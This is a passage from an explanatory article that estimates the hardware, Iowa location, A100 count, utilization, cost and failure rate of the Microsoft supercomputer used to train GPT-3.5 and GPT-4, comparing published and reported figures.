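The cluster's efficiency at that size is unknown, but any result between 32 and 94 percent of Rpeak would have placed it second, behind Fugaku and ahead of Summit. Eagle, with about 14,400 H100s, reached 66 percent.

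## The clusters that trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-4*, the March 2023 post that introduced the model, that it had "co-designed a supercomputer from the ground up" with Azure. According to the post, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a "test run" of the system, fixed the bugs it found, and then trained GPT-4 on the same machine.

The post does not describe the hardware. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. Public information about the GPUs therefore comes from Microsoft, journalists and analysts.

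In November 2021, a few months before GPT-3.5, Microsoft said OpenAI was using both A100 versions "at scale", but did not connect them to any model. In March 2023, Chappell said in a Microsoft article that the company had learned to run "literally tens of thousands" of GPUs in one place on an InfiniBand network, without naming the chip.

At Build 2024, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the company had delivered the GPT-4 system in 2022. He compared the GPT-3 supercomputer to a shark, the GPT-4 system to an orca and the next machine to a whale, but gave no numbers. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers at Microsoft, collected these and other statements in *Microsoft supercomputers*.

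"A year ago" puts GPT-3.5 in about March 2022, so at least part of a system delivered in 2022 was already running in the first months of that year. The system may have grown in stages, since Phil Waymouth, who helped negotiate the OpenAI deal, told Microsoft's writer that the company had been adding capacity to its GPU clusters incrementally. If so, GPT-3.5 may have been trained on fewer GPUs than GPT-4.

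### The site in Iowa

The location of the GPT-4 cluster is better documented than its hardware. In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had built a supercomputing data center in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI to train GPT-4. Smith said of the model, "It was really made in Iowa" (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023, *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*, Associated Press).

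Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* places the machine at the company's data centers in West Des Moines. Its wording is more careful than Smith's: it calls Microsoft's supercomputing systems "instrumental" in developing GPT-4, which doesn't rule out that some of the work happened elsewhere.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reported in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 in Iowa. They believe that the site holds about 25,000 A100s and that OpenAI uses two halls of one building there, with about 19 megawatts of power. The Iowa location is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it trained both models on one system.

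O'Brien and Fingerhut's article also reports that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water into its Iowa data centers in July 2022, the month before OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4. That was about 6 percent of all the water used in the district. Readers can easily mistake this figure for GPT-4's own water consumption, but it covers the data centers as a whole.

The July figure covers all of Microsoft's data centers in West Des Moines, where the company had been running ordinary cloud services since 2012. July is also a hot month. Microsoft cools the site with outside air for much of the year and uses water only when the temperature is above 29.3 °C, so multiplying the July figure by the length of the training run would greatly overestimate the water used.

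By a rough calculation, OpenAI could have accounted for just under half of that water. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the two halls used 19 megawatts all month and evaporation removed all the heat, they would have needed about 21 million liters, or 5.5 million gallons. OpenAI's real share was probably much smaller, because the water runs only in the hottest hours.

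### How many A100s

A March 2023 Bloomberg article, which TechCentral republished, reports that Microsoft had to connect tens of thousands of A100s to meet OpenAI's needs. The reporters interviewed Microsoft executives, but they give the number and the chip's name in their own words, not in a quotation.

The more precise figures come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that the run used 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days and took 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations. They credited "many sources" without naming any. A year later, Patel and Nishball kept the number of operations and the duration but lowered the GPU count to about 20,000, without explaining the change. The firm's 2025 figure for the Iowa site is 25,000 again.

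Patel and Wong described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token. By their account, GPT-4 uses about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on the reported 13 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic that goes into the model itself. At 312 trillion operations a second each, 25,000 A100s can do 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 6.1 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. The model's 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations are 35 percent of that total, which is the MFU.

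| | 25,000 A100s | 20,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| MFU if the run took 90 days | 35% | 44% |
| MFU if it took 100 days | 32% | 40% |
| GPU-hours | 54 to 60 million | 43 to 48 million |

Patel and Wong gave an MFU of 32 to 36 percent, which is consistent with their other figures. This consistency is only weak evidence that the figures are correct, because anyone can calculate the MFU from the GPU count, the training duration and the number of operations.

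Other training runs are better evidence, and they suggest that 25,000 GPUs is more likely than 20,000. Meta's OPT-175B run reached 47 percent of peak at best, but averaged only 24 to 28 percent over two months, including downtime. Patel and Nishball put the best 16-bit runs on trillion-parameter models in 2024 at 40 percent, on newer H100s. With 20,000 GPUs, OpenAI would have had to average at least 40 percent two years earlier, including interruptions. That's possible, but 25,000 GPUs would have required lower utilization. Both counts could also be right if the site held 25,000 GPUs and the GPT-4 run used about 20,000, with the rest kept as spares or running other jobs.

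OpenAI's dates make a much lower A100 count unlikely. If GPT-3.5 finished around March 2022 and GPT-4 in August, the GPT-4 run had about five months at most. At 40 percent MFU, it would have needed about 13,000 A100s to finish in that time, and 10,000 would have taken more than six and a half months. This estimate assumes that the two runs did not overlap, and it still relies on SemiAnalysis's figure for the number of operations.

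Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, is a possible second source. At NVIDIA's conference in March 2024, he said OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, which AIwire (2024) reported as the size of GPT-4. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gives his figure for training a model of that scale as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 percent above SemiAnalysis's figure. He also said that training such a model had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 GPUs of the A100's generation.

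Huang may have been repeating figures that SemiAnalysis had published eight months earlier. His parameter and GPU counts match them, and "apparently" is an odd word for someone reading from company records. However, NVIDIA was well placed to know how many GPUs its customer had bought.

### What the run cost

Patel and Wong estimated that the run cost $63 million, assuming $1 per GPU-hour. At that price, running 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days would cost $54 million to $60 million, so their estimate is slightly high and would require 105 days. Running 20,000 GPUs for the same 90 to 100 days would cost $43 million to $48 million.

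The estimated cost of the run depends more on the price per GPU-hour than on the number of GPUs, and nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knows what OpenAI paid. At the 2026 three-year reservation price for an ND A100 v4 in East US, $1.36 per GPU-hour, the 25,000-GPU run would cost $73 million to $82 million. At the ordinary hourly price, it would cost about $184 million to $204 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, but he did not say what that included.

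Higher cost estimates mostly include more expenses. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that GPT-4 cost $500 million, based largely on leaked figures that put OpenAI's 2022 spending on compute and data at over $400 million. That spending would also include experiments and other models. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told Bloomberg that the supercomputer project had probably cost more than several hundred million dollars, according to TechCentral's copy of the article. Microsoft could keep using that machine for years after GPT-4.

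### Many failures in a "stable" run

Patel and Wong blamed the low MFU partly on a huge number of failures, each of which forced a restart from a checkpoint. OpenAI called the same run "(for us at least!) unprecedentedly stable", which can be true even if there were many failures.

OpenAI was comparing GPT-4 with its own earlier runs, and it may not have been talking about hardware at all. The sentence goes on to say that GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance. The prediction concerned the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted a curve to their results:

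L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, L is the final loss, and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Soon after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI extended the curve to that run's compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

GPU failures waste time and lower the MFU, but they barely affect the final loss, because a run restarted from a checkpoint continues along much the same path. The loss can still fall smoothly to the value OpenAI expected.

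A run this large would also have had many failures even on ordinary hardware. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the failure rate of an H100 at about one per 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 25,000 GPUs would have a failure every two hours, or more than 1,000 over the whole run.

OPT-175B's training run failed more often, with about one restart for every 14,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 25,000 GPUs would have a failure every 34 minutes, or about 4,000 over the run. If each failure wasted ten minutes, the GPUs would have lost about 30 percent of their time, compared with 8 percent at Epoch AI's rate.

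Patel and Wong's claim is therefore plausible even if OpenAI had no unusual problems. If their MFU figure is right, the GPT-4 run also used its GPUs more efficiently than Meta's run did, on a cluster 25 times the size. Meta published a record of its restarts, but OpenAI has not, so outsiders can't count the failures in the GPT-4 run.

### Custom machine or rented VM

Microsoft's descriptions of the OpenAI system differ on whether it was custom. In its article on Iowa, Microsoft called it a "custom computing system", and OpenAI's Katie Mayer spoke of designing such systems from scratch. But Guthrie told Bloomberg, "We didn't build them a custom thing", explaining that it had started as one but that Microsoft always meant to offer the same improvements to other customers.

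Some of the special engineering was in the building. Thousands of GPUs start work at the same moment, which can overload a power supply, so Microsoft had to rethink where it placed the servers and their power. The network was also much larger than those in the public clusters.

In October 2026, a reseller offered 300 racks with 9,600 used A100s on eBay for about $60 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The reseller mentioned a type of network card that Microsoft designed for Azure, so Lockwood concluded in *Microsoft supercomputers* that the racks came from Microsoft. Lockwood suggested that they may be the Iowa supercomputer because the seller's warehouse is in Minnesota.

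Each server has two 64-core AMD Rome processors, eight A100s and 1 TB of memory, according to HardverFokusz's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026). It also has eight 200 Gb/s InfiniBand cards. An ND A100 v4 VM has 96 cores and 900 GB of memory, so it would fit on this server and leave 32 cores and about 100 GB for Azure's own software. If these racks came from Iowa, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on essentially the same type of server that Microsoft rented to other customers.

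The sale might also settle the GPU count. Lockwood wrote that 19,200 GPUs had appeared on eBay, twice the number in the listing, and cited an article from the seller's parent company about a fleet of 21,000 A100s. That fleet mixed 40 GB and 80 GB versions, and OpenAI was using both in 2021. A total of 21,000 would support Patel and Nishball's lower estimate. But a warehouse in the next state is weak evidence of where the servers came from, and servers from one of Azure's public clusters would look the same.

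OpenAI may have used these servers without the VM layer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI rents whole data halls from Azure as "bare metal", meaning physical servers that the customer controls directly, but the arrangement may have been different in 2022. The OpenAI cluster most likely used the ND A100 v4's server design, or something very close to it, in a much larger network, but whether OpenAI ran the VM is unknown.

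### Did GPT-3.5 use A100s too?

The evidence that GPT-3.5 was trained on A100s is less direct. OpenAI says GPT-3.5 was the test run of the new system, and Bloomberg reports that that system had A100s. Chappell told Bloomberg that this architecture had made ChatGPT possible, and the first ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5.

In *CLSAC talk track*, notes for a talk on supercomputers, Lockwood wrote that an A100 machine filling a whole Microsoft data center had trained the model that became ChatGPT. Lockwood worked on such machines, but this account differs from SemiAnalysis's, which describes two halls in one building.

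OpenAI very likely used A100s for the GPT-3.5 test run, because the only other known candidate is the V100 machine that trained GPT-3, and using it would not have tested the new system. However, GPT-3.5 is the name of several models, and OpenAI did not say which one was the test run, so A100s may not have trained them all.

### GPT-4's run next to newer data centers

Microsoft has since built far larger sites. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated for Epoch AI that the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. The site could complete about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took.

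Lee compared the site's estimated 16-bit computing power with estimates of GPT-4's training compute and duration. The duration estimate is the same as SemiAnalysis's, so any mistake in it probably affects this comparison too.

As a rough check, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say each Fairwater building holds more than 150,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. Each GPU is about eight times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so one building equals at least 1.2 million A100s, or 48 to 60 clusters of the size reported for GPT-4. That is somewhat below Lee's 70 but of the same order of magnitude. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.
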